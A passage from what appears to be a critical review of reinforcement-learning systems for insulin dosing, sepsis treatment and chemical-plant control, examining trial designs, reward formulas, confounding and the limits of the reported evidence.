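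The second part is the policy, which chooses doses of 1 to 40 units and tries them on the patient model. The reward formula scores every glucose reading, but as printed it would give them all the lowest score, −1, apparently because of a misplaced bracket. With the bracket in its usual place, the score is 1 at about 112 mg/dl, falls to 0 at 70 and at 180, and reaches −1 at about 219. Any reading below 70 also scores −1, so the reward does not distinguish a reading of 65, which a glass of juice can correct, from one of 30, which can cause a seizure.

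Besides using this reward, the team penalised the policy during training for departing from the doses that doctors had prescribed. This is a sensible precaution, since a policy trained against an imperfect model can learn to exploit the model's errors, as ANYmal's did with the sloping stairs. But it complicates the evaluation that followed, in which the team judged the policy by how closely its doses matched the doctors'.

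### What agreement with doctors measures

RL-DITR's doses differed from the doctors' by an average of 1.10 units on held-back records from the same hospitals and 1.20 units on records from elsewhere. The abstract calls the first figure "superior insulin titration optimization" (*titration* is the gradual adjustment of a dose), but it measures how closely the system imitated the doctors. Copying them exactly would give a score of zero, the best possible, without improving anyone's treatment, and correcting any of their mistakes would make the score worse.

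A small difference is also easy to achieve when doses change slowly. If doctors left a dose unchanged half the time and otherwise changed it by two units, a rule that always repeated the last dose would be off by one unit on average. That is a smaller difference than RL-DITR's, even though the rule ignores the patient's glucose.

Wang and colleagues also found that glucose control was best in patients whose actual dose was close to the recommended one. The AI Clinician's developers had presented the same kind of plot for sepsis. In both cases, patients whose condition is hard to control tend to receive unusual doses, which could produce this pattern even if the recommended doses were no better.

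The comparisons with physicians come closer to testing the quality of the dosing. Three specialists chose doses for 40 patients, and the team measured how much everyone else's doses differed from the specialists' doses.

| Who chose the dose | Average difference from the specialists (units) |
|---|---|
| Junior physicians (1–3 years' experience) | 1.46 |
| Intermediate physicians (4–7 years) | 1.27 |
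| RL-DITR | 1.18 |
| Senior physicians (8–20 years) | 0.95 |

A second comparison used patients from a hospital that had not supplied training data. Specialists saw the system's plan beside the one the patient had received, without knowing which was which, and preferred the system's about 65 per cent of the time. This is a better test because the system can outperform the doctors, not only match them.

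However, the specialists who set the reference doses in the first comparison came from Zhongshan Hospital, one of the two hospitals whose prescriptions the policy had learned to imitate, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared local style. More importantly, no patient in either comparison received the doses being judged. Experts can screen out a dangerous plan, but they can only guess how a particular patient's glucose would have responded.

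### Sixteen patients and no control group

Wang and colleagues then ran the system at the bedside. In May 2022, endocrinologists at Zhongshan reviewed 40 consecutive recommendations. They repeated the review after working with the system for at least two weeks, and adopted 77.5 per cent the second time. Between June and October, 16 patients received doses recommended by RL-DITR for up to five days. A physician decided twice a day whether to adopt the doses, and adopted 90.2 per cent.

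Average glucose fell from 200 mg/dl in the first 24 hours to 155 mg/dl in the last. Time in range rose from 61.4 to 85.5 per cent, while time below 70 mg/dl hardly changed (1.2 to 1.3 per cent). No patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

The patients did well, but they would probably have improved without RL-DITR, because they were in hospital for high glucose, eating standard meals while specialists supervised their insulin. To decide how many patients to recruit, the team estimated from earlier studies and past Zhongshan patients that glucose would start at 11 mmol/l and fall by 2.5 with clinicians' adjustments. With RL-DITR, it started at 11.1 and fell by 2.5. The trial shows only that the system could work on a ward without obvious harm, which is the purpose of a feasibility trial.

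### A randomised trial with a margin of six points

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison with doctors, which the small trial lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 149 patients with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes, at three Chinese hospitals, to a computer system called iNCDSS or to senior physicians with more than ten years' experience in endocrinology. After a day on insulin, each patient spent five days in the trial. The system recommended doses for the next 24 hours, and doctors reviewed them on the morning round. All patients wore a glucose sensor, but neither they nor the doctors saw its readings, so it measured the outcome without influencing treatment.

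The trial used a *non-inferiority* design, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The design suits a system whose main benefit may be saving specialists' time. The margin was six percentage points of time in range, or 86 minutes a day. The system would pass only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference lay above −6 percentage points.

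Time in range was 76.4 per cent with the system and 73.6 per cent with the physicians. The estimated difference was 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 8.0, so the system passed. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 40 minutes in range a day to a gain of nearly two hours. Because the interval includes zero, they do not show that the system was better. The headline of epocrates' news summary for doctors, *AI-assisted insulin titration improves glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* (2025), is therefore misleading.

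The result was also closer to failing than it looks. The planners expected time in range to vary between patients with a standard deviation of 12 points, but it was more than 16, which widened the interval to about 5.4 points on either side of the estimate. If the estimated difference between the groups had been zero, the lower limit would have been about −5.4, and the system would only just have passed.

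Doctors adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations, so the trial tested its doses almost directly. If they had ignored the system and treated both groups alike, the trial could have shown non-inferiority for the wrong reason. However, if almost any reasonable dosing brings glucose down in a specialist ward, two methods can look alike even if one is worse at difficult cases. The three senior physicians in the control group also co-wrote the paper and knew which patients were theirs, though the hidden sensor readings gave them little opportunity to influence the measurement.

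No patient in either group had a glucose below 40 mg/dl. By the rule used for robots, 75 patients without such an event give an upper bound of 3 ÷ 75, so as many as 4 per cent of patients using the system could have one in five days. Patients spent 3.3 per cent of the time between 54 and 70 mg/dl with the system and 3.1 per cent with the physicians. These results are reassuring about mild lows, which are common, but much less informative about severe lows, which are rare.

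An earlier trial used the same design in type 1 diabetes. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, reports that Nimri and colleagues compared an automated adviser with physicians in 122 pump users over six months. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* reports that time in range was 50.2 per cent with the adviser and 51.6 per cent with the physicians, and that the adviser was also non-inferior. This trial lasted much longer than the later one, but both reviews describe the adviser only as artificial intelligence, so the trial cannot count as evidence for reinforcement learning.

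### Was it the same system?

The dates and the papers themselves do not support reading the 149-patient trial as a sequel to RL-DITR, although it came out 20 months later and the two papers share six authors and a lead hospital. Ying and colleagues screened their patients between October 2021 and September 2022, a year before the RL-DITR paper appeared. Zhongshan began running RL-DITR only in November 2021, after the larger trial had started.

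Ying and colleagues credit their system to a different paper, a 2023 proof-of-concept study by Chen and colleagues, and their main text neither cites RL-DITR nor mentions reinforcement learning. The two trials also have separate registrations, and the same hospital had registered a third, a 44-patient randomised trial listed on MedPath as *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Insulin Titration System*. The group evidently worked on automated titration for years, and its systems may share data or components. But the larger trial is evidence for iNCDSS, and the report does not give the evidence about the algorithm needed to count it as a randomised test of reinforcement learning.

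Rodrigues and colleagues' review found seven randomised trials of "AI-assisted" insulin management published between 2020 and 2025, most of them small and short. The technologies included adaptive bolus calculators, conversational programs and neural-network controllers. The review's summary of these technologies does not mention reinforcement learning, and Rodrigues and colleagues warn that "AI-assisted" covers diverse methods.

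### What five days in a specialist ward leave out

Doctors usually judge long-term glucose control by HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. Five days of treatment cannot change it much, and a trial that short cannot show fewer heart attacks or less damage to the eyes and kidneys. It also cannot show whether the system would keep adjusting doses sensibly over months, as patients lost weight, changed their other medicines or fell ill.

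The trial's conditions made insulin dosing easier. Patients ate standard meals at regular times, and their other diabetes drugs stayed the same. The trial excluded people with serious heart, liver or kidney disease and those having surgery. Ying and colleagues note that they also did not study patients taking steroids, which raise glucose, or those whose glucose had risen because of acute illness. Endocrinologists chose the type of insulin treatment before the system took over, so it only had to adjust the doses.

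The case for the system is strongest outside such wards, where a junior doctor or a surgeon may be managing the insulin. If it can match senior endocrinologists, it could well do better than these doctors. But these doctors would also be less likely to notice a bad recommendation, and their patients would be more varied. A trial comparing the system with ordinary care on general wards would test both possibilities.

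A trial should also compare the learned system with a simpler one. Aberer, Hochfellner and colleagues (2026) note in *Glycemic Efficacy and Safety by Using Insulin Degludec and Aspart* that hospitals increasingly use algorithms to dose insulin, and some of these are fixed rules. One formula that Wang and colleagues list lowers the dose by two units if glucose is below 80 mg/dl, leaves it unchanged from 80 to 109 and raises it by two to six units above that. Wang and colleagues compared RL-DITR with such formulas only on old records, and neither trial gave a group of patients doses from a fixed formula. Nobody knows how much of the benefit requires a learned system, as with the office heating that a timer might have controlled nearly as well.

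### Why insulin reached a randomised trial

Insulin dosing is unusually easy to test in a trial because glucose responds to a dose within hours and a sensor can measure it continuously. Each patient therefore provides a lot of information, and 149 patients were enough. Sepsis researchers have to count deaths instead, and would need about 5,200 patients for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20 to 17 per cent.

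Doctors also broadly agree on the target. Long-term studies have linked lower glucose to fewer complications in diabetes, so time in range is a reasonable, though indirect, measure of benefit. Blood pressure is not a comparable measure of benefit in sepsis.

A patient who is awake can treat an insulin overdose with sugar, and a nurse can treat it with intravenous glucose or a glucagon injection. Ward staff who measure glucose several times a day have a good chance of catching low glucose in time, which made it reasonable to let patients receive the system's doses. Treatment is less dependable for someone asleep at home with a pump, because the alarm has to wake that person or someone nearby.

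## 2020 to 2026: sepsis policies in new hospitals and at the bedside

A bad decision in septic shock is harder to recognise than a wrong insulin dose because many patients die even with good treatment. The Imperial College team behind the AI Clinician, a policy that chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, therefore later checked its recommendations for obvious dangers. Another group narrowed the problem to when to start a second vasopressor, a single decision that is easier to study in records and much easier to test in a trial.

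### Four hazardous decisions

Doctors agree that some treatment decisions in sepsis are dangerous, even though they disagree about the right doses. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and earlier research to define four such decisions, then counted how often clinicians and the policy chose each one at 984,269 decision points in the Boston database. In the table, blood pressure is the average over a heartbeat, in mm Hg. Central venous pressure is the pressure in a large vein near the heart, a poor but available guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

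| Situation | Hazardous decision | Decision points | Clinicians chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Blood pressure 55 or less, low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Blood pressure 75 or more, high central venous pressure, over 10 litres of fluid retained | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

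Across the four situations, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions, at 2.2 per cent of decision points. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079, about 7 per cent fewer. It did better than the clinicians in three of the four situations. The difference in the third row of the table could have been chance. The other three differences are less certain than they look, because the statistical test treated every decision as independent, although decisions about the same patient tend to be alike.

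Some decisions classed as hazardous may have been reasonable. Clinicians were more likely to leave very low blood pressure untreated in patients whose organs were working fairly well, and Festor and colleagues suggest that they may have tolerated the low reading for that reason. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure. The team acknowledges that the data still included some dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors had left untreated. The policy may therefore have gained credit for treating people who did not need treatment or whose doctors had judged it futile.

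The team then retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty, chosen by trial and error, for each hazardous decision. The retrained policy recommended 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12 per cent fewer than the clinicians had made. The improvement is modest for a policy trained specifically to avoid these decisions, especially as the team measured it on the training data.

A likely reason is that the original AI Clinician gives the same recommendation to every patient in a state. Suppose a state contains 100 patients, 10 of whom have dangerously low blood pressure, and the policy recommends no treatment. The penalty applies only to those 10 and lowers the average return by, say, 3 points. If treating all 100 would lower the estimated return by 4 points, the policy would still recommend no treatment. Zhao's objection to encoding clinical exclusions only as penalties applies here. A separate check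 on each patient's actual blood pressure could block the recommendation for all 10 before a doctor saw it.

Festor and colleagues argue that the added safety reduced performance only slightly, because the policy's estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90, while the clinicians' value was 0. These numbers are hard to believe. If the reward still ran from −100 for death to 100 for survival, a value of 0 would mean that about half the patients died, but fewer than a quarter of the Boston patients did. A value of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died. Estimates so far from the known death rate cannot show how much the penalty reduced performance. The count of hazardous recommendations is much better evidence, because it requires no guess about what would have happened to the patients.

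### Off-duty doctors and a bedside study

The AI Clinician had learned from American patients treated between 2001 and 2012, so its developers needed to know how it would behave in a present-day British hospital. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of a trial-registry entry, describes two studies. In the first, XP1, the team ran the policy on batches of British patients' data and showed the results to off-duty intensive-care doctors, which the team calls shadow mode. The team used XP1 to connect the software to live hospital records and to check the policy's safety on current patients.

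Off-duty doctors have time to think about a recommended dose and can recognise one that is wildly wrong. But they judge the patient from the same records as the policy and don't see what the doctor at the bedside saw. They also cannot learn whether the patient would have done better on the recommended dose. The registry entry gives XP1's purpose but no results, so it does not show how many recommendations the doctors considered unsafe.

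The second study, XP2, would put the policy on dedicated computers beside real patients in four intensive-care units, three at Imperial's hospitals and one at University College London's. It would enrol 64 participants, which appears to include both patients and doctors. The patients would be within 24 hours of the start of sepsis, and the doctors would all be senior. The study aimed to test whether the system could work in a busy unit, before a large randomised trial of whether it improves patients' outcomes. Its size is enough to reveal a failed data connection or a confusing screen, but far too small to detect a change in deaths.

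The team planned to start XP2 on 28 February 2023 and finish that June. *AI Clinician XP2*, another copy of the entry, retrieved in June 2026, lists the status as "unknown" and gives the planned start date as the date of the last update. The registry uses "unknown" when a study has passed its completion date and nobody has confirmed its status for two years. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's "not yet enrolling" is probably left over from 2023, and neither label shows whether the study took place.

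### Whether doctors follow the advice

When a policy only advises doctors, a bedside study tests their response as well as the policy. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment that used the AI Clinician's recommendations in 24 patient scenarios. Experts picked half of the scenarios so that the policy sometimes agreed with the original doctors about both drugs and sometimes about only one. This variety is needed because accepting a dose the doctor would have chosen anyway does not show whether the advice had any influence.

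Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment in *Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, an abstract for a medical-informatics conference in November 2026. They gave 228 critical-care physicians six written cases and presented AI advice in three different ways. The physicians' decisions moved towards the advice, but the quality of those decisions did not change significantly. Physicians found it easier to correct poor advice when it was stated directly and the screen showed fewer options.

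Doctors may be more careful with real patients than with written cases, where nobody is at risk. Still, the result weakens two common arguments. A high acceptance rate does not show that advice is good, since doctors can follow advice without making better decisions. The doctor's power to reject advice is also a less reliable safeguard than it sounds, because its strength partly depends on the design of the screen.

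Doctors may also want AI advice most on the decisions where they are least able to check it. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians were sceptical of AI advice on routine first steps in sepsis and more open to it on complex choices, such as which vasopressor to use. Only five people took part, so this is weak evidence.

### A second vasopressor, yes or no

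Doctors usually treat septic shock first with norepinephrine, a vasopressor whose dose they raise or lower as blood pressure changes. If that is not enough, they often add vasopressin, but guidelines give no firm rule for when. In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide only when to start vasopressin. Every hour for up to 120 hours, the policy either recommended starting the drug or did not.

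The team developed the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and held back another 628 for testing. It then tested the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals: 3,056 from Boston, 910 from a database covering 208 hospitals across the United States, and 6,251 from a Pennsylvania hospital group. All the patients were already receiving norepinephrine. The table compares the rule with what clinicians did in those 227 hospitals.

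| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose (µg per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ-failure score (0 to 24, higher is worse) | 9 | 7 |
| Median blood lactate (mmol/l) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule's main effect would be to give vasopressin to nearly everybody. It recommended the drug for 87 to 89 per cent of patients in all three datasets, whereas clinicians had given it to almost half the patients in Boston and fewer than a quarter in the other two. The one-hour difference in median starting times understates this change, because the clinicians' median covers the 3,186 patients who received vasopressin, while the rule's covers 8,884, most of whom never received it. In the Boston records, the rule's median starting time was an hour later than the clinicians'.

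Kalimouttou and colleagues compared patients whose treatment agreed with the rule to those whose treatment did not, adjusting for recorded differences. The odds of dying in hospital (deaths divided by survivors) were 19 per cent lower when treatment agreed (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40 per cent of patients die when treatment differs from the rule, this odds ratio means that about 35 per cent die when it agrees. A reduction of that size would be a very large benefit from changing how an existing drug is used.

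CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* describes the 19 per cent as a reduction "compared with usual care", but all the patients received usual care, and the study grouped them afterwards by whether their care matched the rule. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor quoted in the article, makes the more important point that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians.

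The narrow question leaves more patients whose treatment matches the rule, and too few matches was one of the problems that undermined the AI Clinician's score. Suppose doctors start vasopressin each hour in 5 per cent of the patients who have not yet had it, and the rule says to start in the fourth hour. The chance that a patient's treatment follows the rule is 0.95³ × 0.05, or about 4 per cent, so roughly 430 of 10,000 patients match. Once the drug is running, there are no further decisions to match. In the earlier example, with ten choices among 25 combinations, the expected number of matches among 17,000 patients was 0.1. More matches reduce statistical noise, but they don't correct for reasons for treatment that are missing from the records.

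### How little it would take to explain the result

The usual way to express this risk is the *E-value*, which measures how strongly a missing factor would have to affect both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole association. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, which here gives √0.81 = 0.9. The E-value formula requires a ratio above 1, so researchers invert a protective effect, and 1 ÷ 0.9 is 1.11. The E-value is then 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11), or about 1.46. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) give the same figure in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its example. The same calculation for the weaker end of the interval, 0.91, gives only about 1.27.

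So a missing factor that raised the risk of death by 46 per cent, and was 46 per cent more common among patients treated differently from the rule, could account for the entire benefit. One plausible candidate is how quickly doctors dealt with the source of the infection, for instance by draining an abscess, which the study did not record. Murray and colleagues add that antibiotics were missing too. A team that gives the right antibiotic early may also start vasopressin early, and vasopressin would then appear to have saved patients whom the antibiotic saved.

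The reward creates a different problem. Murray and colleagues report that it subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, with further rewards for other short-term changes. Over as many as 120 hours, these small rewards can add up to more than the penalty for a death. The reward also favours vasopressin, the drug under study. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, which lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, so a policy could earn points for starting it in nearly every patient even if doing so saved no lives.

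The study's other main result probably reflects this. Weighted importance sampling estimated the rule's average return to be 31 points higher than the clinicians'. About 41 per cent of the patients in the 227 hospitals died, so preventing every death would have avoided about 8 penalty points per patient, or added 16 points in total if survival also earned 20. If the published difference uses the same scale, most of it must come from short-term readings. The odds ratio is better evidence because it is based only on deaths.

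Murray and colleagues also object to the study's simple comparison rules, such as waiting until norepinephrine reached 0.7, when guidelines already mention starting at 0.25 to 0.5. A fairer test would have used a threshold of 0.25, or a fixed time of six hours after shock began. A rule that treats 87 per cent of patients may do little more than one of these simple rules could.

Randomized trials of vasopressin-type drugs found a combined risk ratio for death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04), which is compatible with the ratio of about 0.9 implied by OVISS. However, those trials mostly tested whether to give the drug rather than when. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that in one of them, VANISH, patients started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.16, lower than the learned rule's 0.20. Early vasopressin is thus a reasonable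 treatment to study, but it could have been proposed without reinforcement learning.

### More estimators, the same records

By 2026 researchers rarely relied on importance sampling alone. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) scores each policy with four estimators because each has different weaknesses. The first simulates patients with a model learned from the records. The second, *fitted Q evaluation*, trains a network to predict the return from a given state and action if the new policy made every later decision. This avoids enormous importance weights, but the predictions are guesswork for treatments that doctors rarely gave. The third is weighted importance sampling, and the fourth combines it with fitted Q evaluation.

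Agreement among the four would make a chance result less likely, but it would not rule out confounding, because all four use the same recorded variables. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) demonstrates this danger with a policy for choosing drugs to prevent blood clots, evaluated on a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. Importance sampling had an effective sample size of only 0.21 per cent, or about 270 patients if the calculation covered the whole registry, so the study relied mainly on fitted Q evaluation. The standard analysis found a small improvement that just reached statistical significance, with an E-value of 4.70. Adding a short-term reward made the result highly significant and raised the E-value to 18.37.

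The study attributes the apparent improvement to confounding. If that is right, even an E-value far above OVISS's 1.46 does not show that a policy is safe, because it depends on an estimate that a change of reward can inflate. The study also estimated each policy's value directly from the network that had chosen its actions. Across about 450 runs, these estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q evaluation. Choosing the action with the highest predicted return tends to favor actions whose returns the network overestimates.

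Two estimators can also disagree about the same sepsis patients. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compares always giving intravenous fluid with never giving it, using an organ-failure measure on which lower is better. One estimator gave 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, with intervals that overlapped almost completely. The other, which allows for treatments missing from the records, gave 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals nearly three points apart. An interval accounts for the limited number of patients but not for the possibility that the estimator's assumptions are wrong, so a reader who saw only the second result would be far too confident.

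The records may contain too little variety to settle such questions. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) tested whether a model predicted changes in sepsis severity better when it was given the clinicians' actions. In preliminary results, the actions made no significant difference. BCOOLER's networks had likewise predicted energy use without relying on the controls. The treatments may have little effect, or doctors may treat similar patients so alike that the effect can't be detected. In either case, the records provide little information for learning a policy.

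*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) tests the recommendations themselves. Ren and Liao use the term "toxic mimicry" for policies that copy harmful patterns in the records, such as the withdrawal of treatment from dying patients. They changed a patient's readings and checked whether the recommended dose changed in the direction that sepsis guidelines imply. One policy reduced the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, although rising lactate usually means that shock is getting worse. A second policy, which they trained with protections against such errors, responded sensibly. Ren and Liao say that fitted Q evaluation cannot detect the first policy's fault.

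The method resembles the unit tests that Luo and colleagues wrote for their chillers, and it has the same limitation. It can expose a policy that contradicts medical knowledge, but a policy that passes may still be no better than the doctors. Still, the method takes few resources and is easy to understand, and developers could reasonably run it before showing a policy to any clinician.

Some researchers are trying to improve the reward instead. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, had a language model read discharge summaries and rate each patient's course from 1, a rapid and possibly avoidable death, to 5, a good recovery. They trained a reward to reproduce these rankings, then used it to train a policy on intensive-care stays from Boston. Patients whose treatment was closer to the policy's recovered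 from shock faster and had more days without organ support, but results for mortality were about the same as with ordinary rewards. Unlike a simple death count, the ratings distinguish between survivors. But doctors write discharge summaries after they know how the patient fared, so the ratings may partly measure how ill the patient was rather than how good the treatment was.

### A trial of the same decision

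A randomised trial has tested when to start vasopressin, but it did not use the learned rule. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, known as VASSPR, which compares two thresholds at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates monthly between recommending vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 and recommending it at 0.4, with the first threshold chosen at random. Doctors can depart from the threshold for an individual patient, but the analysis groups every patient by the threshold assigned to their hospital that month.

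The randomisation removes the main weakness of OVISS, because a month's threshold does not depend on how ill a patient looks or how quickly antibiotics arrive. These factors should therefore balance out. The planners expected 2,050 patients, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in 28-day deaths from 33 to 27.6 per cent, which is about as large as the benefit implied by OVISS. In January 2025 an independent board examined the first eight months of data and recommended continuing. The board would have stopped the trial early only for an overwhelming difference, so its recommendation is little guide to the final result.

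Enrolment was due to close at the end of July 2025. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists July 2026 as the completion date for the main data and December 2027 for the whole study. Another copy of the registry entry, under the same title, lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting.

If the lower threshold saves lives, the result will support the general direction of the learned rule, but it will also strengthen the case for a simpler alternative, because any hospital can adopt a threshold of 0.1 without software. If the two thresholds do equally well, the benefit in OVISS will look more like confounding. The rule might still be better than a threshold at choosing which patients need the drug, but only a trial of the rule itself could show that. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the OVISS researchers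 plan to introduce the model in clinical settings and later expand nationally. This would provide evidence of benefit only if it included a proper comparison group.

### What would settle the argument

Supporters say that these policies are ready for prospective testing, and critics say that patient records cannot show a benefit. Both can be right, because a trial requires a treatment that is plausible and acceptably safe but whose benefit is still uncertain. Records can help establish that a policy meets these conditions.

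The vasopressin rule meets this standard fairly well. It starts a familiar drug at a dose of norepinephrine within the range that doctors already use, and a doctor can see at once what it recommends. The main concern is the number of extra patients who would receive the drug, so a trial should monitor patients with mild shock closely for harm. The AI Clinician is a harder case because its 25 combinations include decisions that its own developers call hazardous. It would need a separate mechanism to block those decisions, published results from shadow mode, and a feasibility study before a large trial would be reasonable.

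Imperial's team has accepted much of this sequence. Festor and colleagues call their safety assessment necessary but not sufficient, and the registry entry for XP2 describes the bedside study as preparation for a randomised trial. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* is more permissive, accepting decision support at this stage but requiring stronger evidence before a system acts without supervision. But the experiment with 228 physicians suggests that unproven advice can still cause harm under supervision.

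Murray and colleagues accept off-policy evaluation as a way to generate hypotheses, but want policies used prospectively before anyone draws conclusions about safety or benefit. They would also like to see the records used to compare policies with sensible simple rules, and to test them with a reward in which short-term gains can never outweigh a death. A policy that failed either test would be a poor candidate for a trial.

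Both sides should therefore accept a randomised trial that compares deaths. The trial would have to record how often doctors followed the policy's advice, because otherwise supporters could blame a lack of benefit on doctors ignoring it. It would also need a third group treated by a simple threshold rule, because otherwise critics could say that any rule favouring early vasopressin would have improved on usual care just as much.

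Adding that third group would require many more patients. A trial comparing two groups needs about 2,900 patients in total to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40 to 35 per cent. If a simple threshold had already reduced mortality to 35 per cent and the learned rule reduced it to 33, detecting the difference between them would take about 17,600. Switching whole hospitals between strategies every month and collecting the results automatically, as VASSPR does, may be the only practical way to study that many patients.

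## 2022 to 2026: chemical plants and data centres under closed-loop control

The owner of a chemical plant can find out within days whether a controller keeps the product within specification, whereas a randomised trial of a sepsis policy needs thousands of patients. Since 2021, companies have given learned policies continuous control of a distillation column, part of a gas plant and the airflow in data centres. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, trained its policy in a simulator of the plant, then had operators carry out its advice by hand before letting it act alone. Meta trained its policy in a physics model of its buildings. A team led from Tsinghua University trained its policy on a data centre's records instead of a simulator, and the operator let the policy control a few cooling units before the rest. All three report savings and no breach of safety limits, but only the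 Tsinghua team published enough detail for outsiders to check its figures.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. One column at the Yokkaichi plant in Japan, which passed from JSR to ENEOS Materials in April 2022, purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat, and as little fresh steam, as possible. Rain or snow could upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. According to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article in Control Global, the operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. The plant had tried and failed to automate this work with its existing control software.

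Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed a learning method called FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming). They tried it on a simulated chemical plant in 2018 and on a set of water tanks in 2019. Yokogawa (2022) describes how the team then prepared a policy for the column:

1. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the policy in it.
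2. They checked the policy against past operating data, including how it would have acted when problems occurred.
3. They checked it on live data, asking whether control was stable, whether the product met its specification and whether experienced operators were satisfied with the instructions.
4. They connected it to the plant's control system, behind the existing emergency shutdown and *interlocks*, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. They also planned how staff would respond if the policy malfunctioned.

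Control Global adds that the third step included six months in advisory mode, when operators decided which settings to accept and typed those into the control system. This was probably the most informative check, because the accepted settings took effect on the real column. It was also practical, since the operators had only two valves to consider every 15 minutes. At that rate, they would have reviewed about 17,500 pairs of settings. Neither company has published the share of settings the operators accepted or their reasons for refusing the rest.

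The policy then controlled both valves directly for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. ENEOS reports no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. But Yokogawa's interview with the plant's staff, *"A world's first" is now routine*, reports that operators telephoned a colleague several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the policy, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Six months of reviewing its advice had evidently not prepared them for everything it would do. The calls also suggest that some operators did not feel free to stop it on their own judgement, which makes their veto a weaker safeguard than it appears.

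After a maintenance shutdown, the test continued for most of a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023. In 2026 Yoshiro Sakura, a production-technology manager at ENEOS, told a Yokogawa conference that it had run for more than four years without model-related problems. This is much stronger evidence than the first run of 840 hours without a takeover. By the rule used for robots, takeovers could still occur as often as every 12 days after the first run, but four years without a problem lowers that limit to one problem about every 16 months.

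That calculation assumes that the policy stayed the same, which the companies' accounts make doubtful. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the same model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown, and the old model may well have been able to cope. But according to the staff interview, a new, more stable version went into use after the April 2022 shutdown. The year-long test evidently used a later version than the 35-day run, and ENEOS was already building another by the time of the interview.

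### Forty per cent of which steam?

Yokogawa's best-known figure for the column is a 40 per cent cut in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. A footnote to the 2023 announcement limits this figure to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If the column used 100 tonnes of steam a day, 20 of them to maintain the level, a 40 per cent cut in those 20 tonnes would save 8 tonnes, or 8 per cent of the total. Yokogawa does not publish the actual amounts, the dates of the manual baseline or any adjustment for weather and production.

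Some saving is plausible, because the policy can adjust two valves together, which plant staff say a person cannot do. A conventional controller might also have achieved some of it. Yokogawa says that neither PID control nor *advanced process control*, which uses a mathematical model to set targets for the PID controllers, could do the task, but the companies do not report a test against a predictive controller newly designed for these two valves. ENEOS chose the column because its existing automation had failed there. That was a sensible way to find a useful application, but it left human operators as the only baseline.

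The companies also call this the world's first adoption of reinforcement learning for "direct control of a plant". Google had given software direct control of its cooling plants in 2018, so the claim holds only for a narrower kind of plant. The 2022 announcement limited the claim to chemical plants.

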